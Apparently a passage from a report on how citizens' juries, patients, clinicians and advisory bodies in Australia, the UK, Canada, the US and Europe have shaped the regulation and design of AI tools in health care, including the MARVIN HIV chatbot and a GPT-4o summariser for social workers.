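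This threshold looks the same as the Australian one but works differently. Australian jurors either supported a recommendation or did not, while jurors using a five-point scale could register doubts about a recommendation and still help it pass. In a jury of 20, for example, a proposal that two jurors strongly support, 14 accept and four reject would pass with 80%. A proposal that 15 strongly support and five reject would fail with 75%, despite having far more strong supporters.

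Such a rule favours proposals that few people find intolerable. This suits principles that everyone will have to follow, including people who opposed them, but it may also exclude a bold recommendation that most jurors strongly support. The five-point scale partly remedies this if organisers publish the full distribution of votes, because a minister can then see which recommendations jurors wanted and which they merely accepted.

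### The UK deliberation

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, ran a public deliberation with the polling company Ipsos.

The workshops took place online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* (2026) reports 78 participants, while an engagement report by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reports 75, perhaps because a few people dropped out. The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) calls the exercise UK-wide, but none of the in-person workshops was in Scotland or Northern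 Ireland.

Over three workshops, participants heard from experts, looked at real uses of AI and compared ways of regulating them. They discussed what regulation should aim for, how to trade off outcomes such as accuracy, speed and equity, what makes a regulatory approach trustworthy, and what safeguards would give people confidence. As in a citizens' jury, participants heard evidence and discussed it, but the exercise led to principles in a research report rather than a list of resolutions, and Ipsos mentions no vote in its summary.

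There were five principles, including these four:

- **Accuracy comes first.** According to Ipsos, participants wanted a tool to match the clinician who would otherwise do the work, "given enough time in a real-world setting".
- **Human oversight is a condition of use.** This applies above all to high-risk uses such as diagnosis.
- **Regulation should be proportionate to risk.** Administrative tools can have lighter requirements, but all tools need robust oversight.
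- **No group should receive worse care because of AI.**

Participants also wanted regulators to monitor tools continuously and step in when problems emerged. They valued speed, especially to reduce waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were in place.

The British standard for accuracy is probably higher than the Australian one. The Australian jury compared AI with current practice, whereas the British participants seem to have had in mind a clinician who has enough time. If a doctor is finishing her notes at nine in the evening, an AI scribe might easily write a fuller note than she does, but not as good a note as she would write with 20 quiet minutes. The Australian standard would allow the scribe, while the British one might not. If the doctor won't get those 20 minutes, the stricter standard leaves the patient with the worse note.

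Scribes are also hard to classify by risk, because writing a note seems administrative, but the next doctor may rely on its record of allergies when prescribing. The charity National Voices explored this problem for the Commission in separate online workshops with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Participants discussed a scribe, a system for triage and booking, and diagnostic AI. They were generally more comfortable with low-risk administrative uses, but their acceptance depended on the consequences of an error, whether someone could detect and correct it, and whom it affected. By those criteria, a scribe is fairly safe if the doctor reads the note while she remembers the visit, but much less safe if she reads it a week later or not at all.

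These groups raised issues that a cross-section of the public might miss. Carers doubted that AI could capture emotional context, and wanted other routes to care so that people who struggle with digital services would not receive second-tier care. People with a learning disability wanted simple explanations and simple ways to consent. All the groups wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where necessary.

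Polls show how common some of these attitudes are. When The Health Foundation asked people to choose between safeguards and benefits such as speed and economic growth, 70% chose safeguards and 30% chose the benefits. Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study* adds that 72% wanted strong evidence requirements even if these slowed the introduction of new tools. AI-generated advice about non-urgent care in the NHS App, the health service's app for patients, was the item closest to a chatbot. It had the least support of the proposed features, with 49% happy to use it and 32% not.

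In the polls, a much larger sample also put safeguards ahead of speed, without workshops or experts. This helps answer the common objection that 78 people are too few, because it shows that the result of the deliberation was not simply a product of who attended or what the experts told them. The Health Foundation found that 80% of NHS staff supported the use of AI for patient care, compared with 54% of the public, so a regulator that listened mainly to professionals would hear a more favourable view than the public holds.

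### What the National Commission recommended

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, the same day as the report on the deliberation. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they "respond directly" to the public's views. The main ones match fairly well:

| What the public wanted | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
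| Monitoring after a tool comes into use | Continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life |
| Regulators who can intervene | Stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA |
| To know when AI is part of their care | A new expectation that patients will be informed, applied proportionately |
| Safety before speed | Staged authorisation, with new models under close supervision at first |

The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about particular devices, including adverse incidents.

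The findings reached the Commission in time. Its representatives helped to design the deliberation and could observe the in-person discussions, and its members received an advance copy of the report and a briefing. It is unclear whether the findings changed anything. Professional bodies had also told the Commission that existing oversight did not suit systems that change over time, so it might well have recommended continuous monitoring anyway. The expectation to be informed is better evidence of public influence, because the MHRA attributes it to what patients said. It is vaguer than the Texas law on disclosure and closer to the approach of Mello, Char and Xu, who would vary what patients are told according to the tool.

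Staged authorisation fits the public's priorities less well. The MHRA compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. According to HTN, a health technology news site, new tools would go to healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra controls and evidence-gathering before full authorisation. The MHRA hopes this will give UK patients "world-first access" to promising models. Participants had wanted accuracy assured before speed was considered, but the learner stage is partly meant to establish how accurate a tool is in practice, so some patients will encounter it before its accuracy is known.

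A learner driver has a supervisor in the next seat. For a model that drafts replies, the supervisor could be a clinician who reads every draft, which would probably satisfy most participants. It is less clear who would supervise a chatbot that answers a worried parent at three in the morning. Neil Lawrence, who chairs the Commission's technology working group, made a related point about generative AI, which can behave differently in different circumstances and change after deployment. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a single approval.

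The participants wanted a rule that a tool must match a clinician who has enough time, but the MHRA's summary of the recommendations does not mention one. They also wanted robust oversight of every use, including administrative ones, while the MHRA regulates only products that their manufacturers intend for a medical purpose. Whether it regulates a scribe or a tool for drafting messages may therefore depend on how the manufacturer describes the product. Other laws, such as those on data protection, apply to tools that the MHRA does not regulate, but they were not written to ensure that notes are accurate.

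### Who had agreed to answer

A well-run citizens' jury can still change nothing if nobody has to respond to its recommendations. The most useful commitment would be for a body with the power to act to agree, before the jurors meet, to publish by a set date which recommendations it accepts, which it rejects and why. The body would still be free to reject all of them.

The Australian jury had nothing like this. In the invitation, the organisers promised only to share the recommendations with decision-makers in health care. They sensibly invited observers from organisations that might act on the results, but attending did not commit those organisations to do so. Carter and colleagues published their paper 13 months after the jury finished and report no official response to it. The Australian government had replied in January 2024 to its own consultation on safe and responsible AI, but the paper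 mentions that reply only as background. In Ireland, too, the organiser could pass the recommendations on but could not carry them out.

The UK came closer. *Regulation of AI in healthcare*, which the MHRA published while the Commission was still collecting evidence, described a programme to make patients' views "central to the Commission's work". The participants were therefore advising a body that was waiting for their conclusions and had a report to write. But the Commission itself can only advise. The MHRA and the government have promised a formal response "in due course" to the Commission, not to the participants, so ministers will not have to explain why they rejected something that participants wanted if the Commission left it out.

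In October the MHRA published *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), a guide to how the recommendations could make health care AI safer, clearer and fairer. Publishing the guide doesn't mean the agency has accepted the recommendations.

Stanford's much smaller panel has one advantage over the Australian and British exercises. The committee that receives its advice can ignore it, but must still decide about the tool the patients discussed.

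### Who replies to the letter

The Australian response rate of 1.8% does not make the jury worthless, because the quotas corrected for several obvious imbalances. They could not correct for interest in the subject. Suppose that a fifth of the 6,000 households were keen to discuss AI in health care, and that 4% of these replied, compared with about 1.3% of the rest (the split is invented, but the total is right):

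1,200 × 0.04 = 48 keen volunteers

4,800 × 0.0127 ≈ 61 other volunteers

The keen fifth of the population would then make up 44% of the 109 volunteers. Quotas for age and education would not lower that share much, because there are keen and indifferent people of every age. Carter and colleagues accept that their jurors may have been more civic-minded and more interested in the topic than most Australians. Organisers could ask applicants about their attitudes to AI and add a quota for them, but they would need a good survey of the public to set it.

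A fee, a borrowed computer and a paid hotel room reduce a different kind of bias by making it possible for someone on a low income to take part. They do little for a shift worker who cannot get a free weekend or a patient who needs an interpreter. The separate groups that National Voices convened are probably a better way to hear from people whom a general jury will always miss.

A consultation can reach many people while few of them deliberate. Polls and open meetings are useful, but answering a ten-minute survey does not involve weighing the evidence. The MHRA says the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, which it calls the largest engagement of its kind in the UK. The three-workshop deliberation and the National Voices groups together involved about 104 people, or less than 1% of the total. In May, 363 people joined an open online meeting live, and the Commission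 received 180 questions but had time to answer only some.

### Who writes the question

In Australia, the research grant was for work on diagnosis and screening, which narrowed the jury's question. The researchers discussed the wording over several months with the experts and an independently chaired reference group drawn from industry, regulation, consumer organisations and clinical practice. They would like to consult for longer next time. The jurors still went well beyond diagnosis, and the lead facilitator chose to support them.

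The organisers' framing probably influenced the jury's answer in subtler ways. The formal question included the words "if any", which allowed jurors to reject AI altogether. In the invitation, however, the organisers asked, "How do we use artificial intelligence to check for diseases and who should decide?" This wording assumes that AI will be used, and people who opposed its use might have discarded the letter. The organisers also mentioned in the invitation that AI often fails people who already miss out on care, and later asked jurors what to do about algorithmic bias and unfair outcomes. Fairness became one of the two most frequent concerns in the recommendations, though it might have done so without these prompts.

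The UK questions were all about how to regulate AI, and participants were not asked whether the NHS should spend its money on AI or on something else. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare later concluded that the central question was "not whether AI should be used in healthcare" but under what conditions. Most people may well agree, but the deliberation could not have shown otherwise, because participants who would have preferred more receptionists to a booking system had no obvious place to say so. The Commission (2026) also describes its mission as supporting the government's ambition to make the NHS the world's most AI-enabled health system, which would be a difficult starting point for a debate about using less AI.

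Poll questions are just as sensitive to framing. Most people choose safeguards when asked to choose between safeguards and speed. The majority might be different if the question presented the same trade-off through a patient who has waited five months for a scan and could get the result tomorrow by having software read it first. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two juries the same evidence and differently worded questions. This would cost about twice as much as a single jury, and Carter and colleagues found that even one good jury is expensive.

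## Tools designed with patients and clinicians: three projects

Participants in the UK deliberation asked for accurate AI with human oversight, and left regulators to work out how accurate it should be and how much oversight it needs. People who design a tool have to settle such details themselves, including what the software does when it does not understand a question. Patients in Montreal helped develop a chatbot for people with HIV, social workers in San Francisco advised on software that summarises patients' records, and 11 people with heart failure redesigned a European tool for predicting risk. The San Francisco software runs on a language model, and the Montreal team is adding language models to its chatbot, which began without them, but the heart failure tool is not a language model.

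### MARVIN and the Montreal Model

MARVIN, short for Minimal AntiRetroViral INterference, answers questions in English and French from people who take antiretroviral drugs for HIV. Researchers at the McGill University Health Centre and Polytechnique Montréal began developing it in 2020. The original version matched each question to one of more than 30 topics and returned an answer that the health care team had written in advance.

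*Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2024) describes a content team of two clinicians, two pharmacists, four patients, two engineers and several developers. Patients and health professionals worked out together which parts of self-care people found difficult. The professionals checked the medical content, and patients tested the chatbot with the engineers. This level of patient involvement was unusual. In a review the paper cites, only eight of 16 chatbot studies mentioned involving patients, and only three properly explained how.

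The team follows the Montreal Model, a framework for partnership between patients and health professionals. It describes several levels of patient and public involvement. The highest is co-construction, in which patients and the public help create a service or study, from the first research question to the publication of results. Arnstein would have classed co-construction as partnership, but the Montreal Model has no equivalent of the top rung of her ladder, citizen control.

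*Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of how the partnership worked. Its authors include patient partners and Marie-Pascale Pomey, lead author of a 2015 article on the Montreal Model. They know the project well but are describing their own work, and they call their recommendations reflections, not demonstrated effects.

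### Who decided what

The same plan now covers a family of chatbots, including versions for community pharmacists, people with breast cancer and children with infections. It divides the decisions like this:

| Stage | Patients and other participants | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Describe when they would use a chatbot and what it should cover, in four two-hour focus groups of about five people | Listens and collects data |
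| Co-design | Validate content in three two-hour workshops and vote on changes to the user experience | Builds prototypes and tests them with the design committee |
| Usability trial, planned for 30 people | Use the chatbot for three weeks, then answer a survey; some join a focus group | Revises the chatbot and repeats the trial if scores are too low |
| Public release | Use it when they like and fill in a questionnaire every two months for a year | Monitors use and updates the chatbot |
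| Oversight | Report mistakes; expert patients sit on a governance board | Checks conversation logs every week and corrects errors |

The original HIV chatbot had a slightly smaller trial, with 28 patients in April 2021. They found it easy to use and said they intended to use it, but it often failed to recognize questions outside its list or worded unexpectedly.

Patients have more power at the co-design stage than at any other. A committee of patients, health professionals and researchers meets every two weeks between workshops, and its votes affect the product. But neither account of the project gives the patients' share of the votes, so it is unclear whether they could win a vote against the professionals.

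The committee can also hold a prototype back. Its members rate each prototype on a 28-item scale, and the average must be at least 4 out of 5 both overall and in the sections on information and health-related quality. In the trial that follows, users' scores must exceed 68 out of 100 for usability and 24 out of 30 for acceptability. Committee members can't take part in this trial, so the scores don't come from people who helped design the tool.

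The usability threshold is stricter than it looks, because the team has to show that the true average is above 68 and that a high score was not just luck. If 30 users' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), their average would need to be about:

68 + 1.70 × 15 / √30 ≈ 72.7

Patients helped choose what the HIV trial measured, but the thresholds came from the researchers who developed the scales or from earlier studies. The scales measure whether people like a chatbot and find it useful, so a chatbot that is pleasant but wrong could meet the thresholds. Patients at Duke were satisfied with messages from GPT-3.5, but they were not checking whether the medical content was correct either. MARVIN's accuracy depends on the people who validate its content.

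### What patients changed, and who stayed away

Patients told the team that their main challenge was taking their medication consistently, so the team designed MARVIN to help with this. Patients and professionals also asked for reminders between clinic visits and for information about the rules on international travel, which a developer without HIV might have overlooked. Later, discussions about privacy led the team to weigh open-source language models against more powerful commercial ones.

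The evidence is weaker for smaller changes. Jaiswal and colleagues report that patients' feedback improved the interface, but they give no example of a screen before and after the feedback, or of a request the team refused. The research plan includes counting the requirements and recommendations participants make and interviewing the committee about its influence, which would show much more clearly what the partnership contributed.

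Safety became the most concrete principle in MARVIN. Ma and colleagues worried that the chatbot might, for example, tell someone who had missed a dose to stop the medication completely. The chatbot therefore does not answer a question that it has interpreted with low confidence. After two failed attempts, it apologises and suggests contacting a health professional. This safeguard probably came from the engineers, but patients received a related right to decide, because the committee must validate the content before MARVIN can use it.

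The team did not turn inclusiveness into a feature. Women were under-represented among the early users, and Jaiswal and colleagues think the recruitment method probably contributed. The team took whoever was available through clinic referrals and announcements by foundations and associations, so people without those connections were less likely to hear about the study.

The other likely reason is that MARVIN ran on Facebook Messenger, so participants needed a Facebook account and had to accept the company's privacy policies. The team had chosen Messenger partly to include more people, since it was familiar and worked on phones, tablets and desktop computers. But Messenger keeps a record of the conversation, and a woman whose partner does not know she has HIV might reasonably refuse to discuss antiretroviral drugs there, especially on a shared phone. This is only a guess, because the researchers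 do not report how many women took part or whether they asked women why they stayed away.

Ma and colleagues had already named distrust of Facebook as a possible barrier and were considering a separate app or web page. A quota for women, or a rule that the trial could not end until enough women had taken part, would have exposed the problem sooner. The team set thresholds for usability and acceptability but not for the makeup of the sample.

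### Approved sources and unapproved sentences

In 2024, Ma and colleagues left language models out of the plan because they considered them hard to interpret and worried that the models would pass on unverified health information. But the scripted chatbot's main weakness was in understanding what people meant, which language models do much better. By December 2025, the team was moving to a hybrid design that includes language models.

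The new design uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of approved documents and the language model writes an answer based on them. Committees that include patients review and rank the documents. The design reduces invented facts, but it also changes what patients control. The health care team had approved every answer in the scripted version in advance, whereas now people approve the documents and the model writes sentences that nobody has read. It might leave out a warning from an approved leaflet or combine two correct statements into bad advice.

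The team had planned an event for 2026 that could restore some of this control. About 60 to 80 people, including patients, carers, clinicians and engineers, would work in mixed teams to write prompts for the children's version. A jury would score the chatbot's replies for qualities such as clarity and cultural safety, and developers would then turn the scoring criteria into automatic tests.

A more limited use of language models keeps more of the earlier design. In *AI-powered preventive intervention for stigma and suicidal ideation in HIV self-management*, Villanueva, Ma and colleagues (2025) added ChatGPT to MARVIN to sort incoming messages into self-harm, insults and everything else. If a person has written the reply to each kind of message, the model can misclassify a message but cannot make up the advice.

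Patients have less say over the project as a whole. Members join the governance board at the research team's invitation, and the board was to meet in full once a year and give outside advice. In December 2025, a board for the language model version was still in preparation. Neither account describes such a board as having the power to stop a release.

### Experts with an hour to spare

The social workers at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital could offer only one hour every few weeks and the occasional email, while patients on the Montreal committee could meet every two weeks. San Francisco General is a safety-net hospital, meaning that many of its patients are poor or have little access to care elsewhere. Its 23 inpatient social workers find out whether patients have somewhere to live, enough to eat and a safe place to go after discharge. Before meeting a patient, they search old notes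 for this information. This work takes the team more than 300 hours a week, or about 13 hours each.

*When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o do the first search. The data scientists had plenty of time but knew little about social work. The researchers call it a catch-22 that the places that most need such help have the least time to design it.

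The usual methods failed. The data scientists shadowed social workers and then wrote the prompts themselves, but they still did not understand the job well enough. They hoped to use old social work notes as example summaries, but those notes recorded conversations with patients, not what was in the chart. Social workers made the right kind of summary in their heads, so no written examples existed. Asking them to refine the prompts or label notes also failed because they had time for only a few. Kothari and colleagues explain in the published version of the paper that textbooks were too far removed from hospital practice to be a substitute.

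Before wording the prompt, the researchers had to establish which of the many facts in a record a social worker would want to see, and they concluded that this was the harder task.

### Fifteen items instead of a summary

The team recruited clinicians and clinical researchers with some data science experience as intermediaries. It also gave up on a free-flowing summary and divided the task into 15 items, such as housing, food, alcohol use, medical equipment and relatives' contact details. People could then define and check each item separately.

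The data scientists drafted each definition using training materials for new social workers and phrases from old notes. The intermediaries then labelled a few notes by following the same instructions as the model, which showed where the instructions were unclear. Only the questions they could not resolve went to the social workers.

The mental health prompt, for example, at first asked for any mention of mental health and of what staff had done about it. The team then added local facilities and psychiatric holds to look for, drawn from the training materials. The intermediaries supplied a definition that included depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and symptoms that interfere with a person's life. Finally, the team added examples from old notes, including some that should not count, such as a resident who simply felt scared.

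The social workers contributed only a few hours but had a large effect. They explained distinctions that the others had missed and pointed out that some of the training materials were out of date. They also led the team to replace the item on interpersonal violence with a broader one, "safety concerns", which also covers repeated falls and self-neglect. Recognising interpersonal violence in a note turned out to require professional judgement that the rest of the team lacked, so nobody else could check the model's work on the original item.

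This made the item easier to validate but less specific. A social worker preparing to meet a patient may need to know about a violent partner before she knows about a fall in the bathroom. The social workers had no time to check the results, so the team built a tool whose results other people could check, and the lack of time affected both what the tool looks for and how long it took to design.

### What 89% agreement means

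The team first used GPT-4o, the model the tool runs on, to judge the tool's answers on 1,216 notes from 99 patients. GPT-4o accepted 77% of the answers produced with the first prompts and 95% of those produced with the last. Four data scientists and intermediaries then labelled 85 notes by hand. The tool's answers matched their labels 89% of the time, as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

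That equality is less impressive than it sounds, because only a tenth of the notes, about eight or nine, had more than one human reader. On mental health, the human readers agreed with one another only 63% of the time. High agreement on rare problems can also mislead. If five of the 85 notes mentioned a problem, a tool that never found it would still agree with a perfect reader on:

80 / 85 ≈ 94% of the notes

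Kothari and colleagues report a measure that corrects for chance agreement in an appendix.

The tool did worst on the reason for calling in a social worker (65% agreement) and on patients' contacts (72%). The judge had accepted 92% and 99% of the tool's answers on these items, so a team that relied on the judge alone would have missed the problem. A missing phone number matters when a social worker is trying to reach the daughter of a patient who can't go home alone.

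Social workers helped to train the people who did the final labelling, but took no part in it themselves. The 89% therefore measures how well the model followed the team's definitions, not whether the result is what a social worker needs. Kothari and colleagues write, without giving figures, that social workers thought the prototype very likely to speed up their work. The team had yet to test it in real use.

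*The Whole Person Care Navigator* (2025), a funding proposal from the same group at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a suitable test. A randomised trial would use the record system's logs to measure how long social workers spend on charts. Reasons to stop would include low use, bad feedback and persistent errors. These criteria are more definite than the maternal health study's advice to be "ready to abandon" a tool without clear benefits. A researcher who commented on the proposal warned that clinicians do not always use even co-designed tools, and said that very few had used the ones in her team's earlier study.

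### Staff time and patients' secrets

The method is a sensible way to use a few hours of expert time, but a hospital could also try to provide more hours. Suppose the tool saved 30 of the 300 hours that social workers spend on charts each week. Releasing two social workers for a full day each would take about 16 hours, which the hospital would recover in the first week. But they would have to label the notes before the tool saved any time. The proposal estimates that social workers already cannot help with a quarter of inpatients, so some patients would have to wait during the labelling. A grant for such a project should probably pay for replacement staff as well as data scientists.

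The tool puts transparency into practice by showing quotations from the original notes with each item, so that a social worker can check it. A green mark means the team has validated that kind of item, and an orange mark means the reader should verify it. Most AI-written summaries don't indicate which items are less reliable, but these marks at least show a busy reader where to be careful.

The tool has no comparable feature for privacy, although its items include drug use, abuse and fear of deportation. This information was already in the record but scattered over many notes, and the tool collects it in one place. Under the proposal, UCSF would show the summary to hospital doctors every day as well as to social workers. One commenter urged the team to involve experts on partner violence in the design, so that sensitive facts would not reach the wrong people. An abusive husband, for example,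 could read the screen over a doctor's shoulder.

Patients might have raised this concern earlier, but Kothari and colleagues consulted only staff. The proposal mentions patient interviews as a possible step after the tool is in use. Some patients would probably welcome a tool that spared them from explaining again that they are homeless. Others may have told one nurse something they didn't want every doctor to read.

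### Eleven patients redesign a risk tool

In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) asked patients what a tool should be for, as well as whether they liked it. A European project was developing AI to predict cardiovascular risk. Tools of this kind can help a doctor decide, for example, whether someone who comes to the emergency department can safely go home. Eleven people with heart failure took an online course, attended a webinar and then met for two days.

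The organisers based the five sessions on FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care. Its name comes from six principles: fairness, universality (working in different hospitals and countries), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The guideline covers a tool's whole life, from design to monitoring, and the workshop used the parts about design. Participants did practical activities based on the principles, then designed their own ideal tool. In effect, the organisers turned the principles into design questions. The questions in this table are a reconstruction, but the answers come from the patients' designs.

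| Principle | A question for designers | The patients' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Who is the tool for, and what will they do with the result? | Patients as well as doctors, with plain words and clear next steps in place of a number |
| Robustness | What happens when the model cannot make a reliable prediction? | It gives no prediction |
| Explainability | How much explanation does the user need? | Several layers, with the patient choosing how much to see |

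The patients were used to commenting on things other people had made, and at first they expected to do so again. Once they felt free to design, two groups working separately produced nearly the same idea. Both turned a tool for clinicians into one for patients. They also wanted it to consider the whole person, not just test results, and to include emotional safeguards, because the prediction might concern their own death. None of the six principles deals directly with the shock of reading such a prediction, so the patients seem to have added something the guideline lacked.

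The agreement between the groups is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both groups had taken the same course and worked through the same activities. Some support comes from AI4HF, a European project on AI for heart failure, which reported through the news service AlphaGalileo that patients in its working groups also wanted more than a calculator for their risk of hospitalisation or death. They wanted advice about symptoms such as breathlessness.

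Patients and emergency doctors need different tools. A doctor with a full waiting room may want a single number, while a patient at home may want to know whether to call someone if her ankles swell. The developers could build two displays on top of one model, but they would need to test both, and the patients' version would need information about daily life that a hospital record may not contain.

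### When the tool stays silent

Asking a tool to withhold unreliable predictions turns non-maleficence into a requirement that engineers can implement. MARVIN already does something similar when it reports that it could not interpret the input. In both cases, someone has to choose the confidence level below which the software gives no answer. The patients supplied the principle, but the paper's summary of their designs does not specify a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more false alarms and false reassurance but leaves more people without an answer.

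Those people may not be a random group. Suppose that a tool withholds predictions from 10% of 900 patients who resemble the people in its training data, and from 40% of 100 patients who do not. It would be silent for 130 people:

900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.40 = 130

The smaller group makes up a tenth of the patients but almost a third of those 130 (40 patients). Giving no prediction is probably still better for them than giving a wrong one, but a developer should report how often this happens in each group. The display also needs careful design, because a frightened patient might take a blank screen as bad news. In the emergency department, the doctor still has to decide whether to send the patient home, even without a prediction.

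### A design without a builder

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues do not report that anyone has built the redesigned tool. In their August 2026 study, they wrote that the designs "will now feed back into our project", which does not commit them to adopting any part of the designs. The participants pointed out that one workshop is not enough and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished product. For example, a grant for a clinicians' tool may not pay for a patients' tool.

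The design supported autonomy because each patient would decide how much to learn about her own risk. But the participants gained no right to decide what the project did next. The Montreal committee could vote on changes to a chatbot, while the heart failure patients had to rely on the developers' goodwill.

Involving more people does not solve this problem if they arrive late. The European Society of Cardiology describes a heart failure project that engaged more than 200 stakeholders in two years. In its third round of meetings, patients and clinicians at five sites commented on a first version of a risk prediction tool, particularly its visual design. Such comments can make a display clearer, but by that stage it is hard to change whom the tool is for. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues recommend treating the intended user as an open question. The answer is easiest to change before the grant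 application, when doing so only requires rewriting a paragraph.

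## Principles written by expert committees, patient groups and nurses

The heart failure patients designed the tool they wanted but depended on others to build it. People who write principles themselves have more control, at least in theory, because they choose the themes and wording. Since 2024, expert committees, patient advocates and nurses have written lists of principles for health care AI. Most cover AI in general, but one covers the family of models that includes today's chatbots.

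### Three committees

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in text, images or other data and produce output of a different kind. The guidance considers five uses: diagnosis and care, patients' own questions, paperwork, training and research. WHO based it on six principles from 2021, which a panel of international experts had drawn up over two years. They cover autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, accountability, equity, and sustainability.

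WHO's 2024 guidance contains more than 40 recommendations. WHO recommends that developers involve patients and clinicians from the early stages of design, and that governments have a regulator assess the models and require independent audits once a model is in wide use. WHO cannot enforce these recommendations, so they have force only if a government turns them into law or a hospital adopts them.

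The National Academy of Medicine, a non-profit that advises on US health policy, published its AI Code of Conduct in May 2025, a year after inviting comments on a draft. The steering committee's members came from health systems, technology companies, universities and patient advocacy. The code is voluntary and has six commitments: advance humanity, ensure equity, engage the people affected, improve the well-being of the workforce, monitor performance, and keep innovating and learning.

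Patients had some access to this process. Andrea Downing, a patient advocate, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2024) that the academy had invited her group to join a workgroup with federal agencies, health systems, developers and researchers. She called it "a bit of a test" of how far patients could push for change.

The guidance closest to a hospital's daily work came in September 2025 from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. They ask hospitals for seven things: rules and a governance structure for AI, privacy and openness with patients, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety problems, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. Hospital administrators were well represented through the coalition.

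This guidance is also voluntary, but the Joint Commission could turn it into an accreditation standard. Hospitals would find that much harder to ignore, because a hospital that loses accreditation may have trouble getting paid by public insurers. When the two organisations published the guidance, they planned only practical playbooks and a voluntary certification.

Wells (2026) argues in *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* that CHAI failed to develop independent benchmarks and now follows priorities set by corporate members. Wells works for the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, so this is an opponent's view. The guidance for hospitals shows that CHAI was still working on standards in 2025, although asking hospitals to check quality is easier than building the tests they would need.

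### Thirty-seven experts and eight letters

A workshop can bring patient advocates and specialists together before anyone has written a draft. *PREFER-IT* (2025) is a framework for inclusive medical AI based on a five-day workshop with 37 people from health care, ethics, law, social science, AI and patient advocacy. The abstract describes them all as experts and doesn't give the number of patient advocates. That number matters because being the only advocate among 36 professionals would be very different from being one of ten advocates.

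Participants used methods from design to identify three problems: how to include people's experience throughout a tool's life, how to collect data fairly, and how to write regulations that protect human rights. The researchers then analysed participants' views and arrived at eight principles:

- participatory and co-design approaches
- representative and diverse data
- education and digital literacy
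- fairness
- ethical and legal accountability
- real-world validation and feedback
- inclusive communication
- technical interoperability, meaning that systems can exchange data

The principles' initials spell the framework's name, which makes the list easy to remember but hard to change, because adding a ninth principle or giving an existing one a better name would spoil the acronym. Neither safety nor privacy has its own heading. The nine maternal health principles had no heading for safety either, which suggests that people who set out to write about inclusion tend to take safety for granted.

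The framework is useful in practice because it connects each principle to stages in a tool's life and to five layers: humans, data, system, process and governance. A developer can then ask what fairness requires when collecting records, and again when the hospital monitors results.

### Twelve patient advocates

Downing's group, The Light Collective, began with a privacy scandal in 2018, when the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained private information about more than 50 million Facebook users. Downing was moderating a Facebook support group for more than 10,000 people who had survived cancer or were at high risk of it. She looked into the platform and found a flaw that could have exposed the members of any closed group. The Light Collective took its complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and was unhappy with the ruling.

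*Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum* (Ostherr, 2025) describes how the group wrote its statement of AI rights. Two of the group's members are co-authors of the article. The group collected public comments, asked selected stakeholders for private ones, and combined both in a draft. Twelve people then met every two weeks from December 2023 to June 2024, debated priorities and wrote the final paper together. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for part of the work.

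All 12 had personal experience of illness or care and had already worked to make patients partners in research, so they could argue with a hospital lawyer on fairly equal terms. They were less typical of patients than even Stanford's trained panel, but they controlled the text to the end, whereas researchers turned the discussion into principles in the maternal health study and at PREFER-IT.

Heath, in *Patient advocates explore a patient bill of rights for AI*, summarises the seven rights in the draft:

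| Right | What it would give patients |
|---|---|
| Patient-led governance | A part in designing AI and writing the rules for it |
| Independent duty to patients | AI that is bound to serve the patient first, as a doctor is |
| Transparency | Notice of how AI uses their data and when advice comes from an algorithm, and access to evidence that the tool works |
| Self-determination | The chance to opt out of AI-generated medical decisions or appeal them |
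| Identity, privacy and security | Protection from scams and misinformation, and notice of security breaches |
| Right of action | A legal claim if AI harms them |
| Shared benefit | A fair share of what others gain from their data |

Downing said that other groups had written their standards "largely in the absence of input from patient communities". This is a little harsh on the National Academy of Medicine, which had invited her in, but more accurate about hospitals. Heath cites a Deloitte survey of 60 health care executives in which well over 70% were focusing on data issues as they introduced generative AI, but only 45% were focusing on educating patients about it.

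The statement has had some influence on discussion. *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology*, a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, presents the seven rights as something patients should learn and demand.

### Seven rights from a nurses' union

In April 2024, National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, issued its *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights*, which sets out seven rights covering person-to-person care, safety, privacy, transparency, professional judgement, autonomy and collective advocacy. The union lists no drafters and describes no consultation or vote, so this document has the least visible process of all those discussed here. However, the union's leaders must face their members at elections, while expert committees do not.

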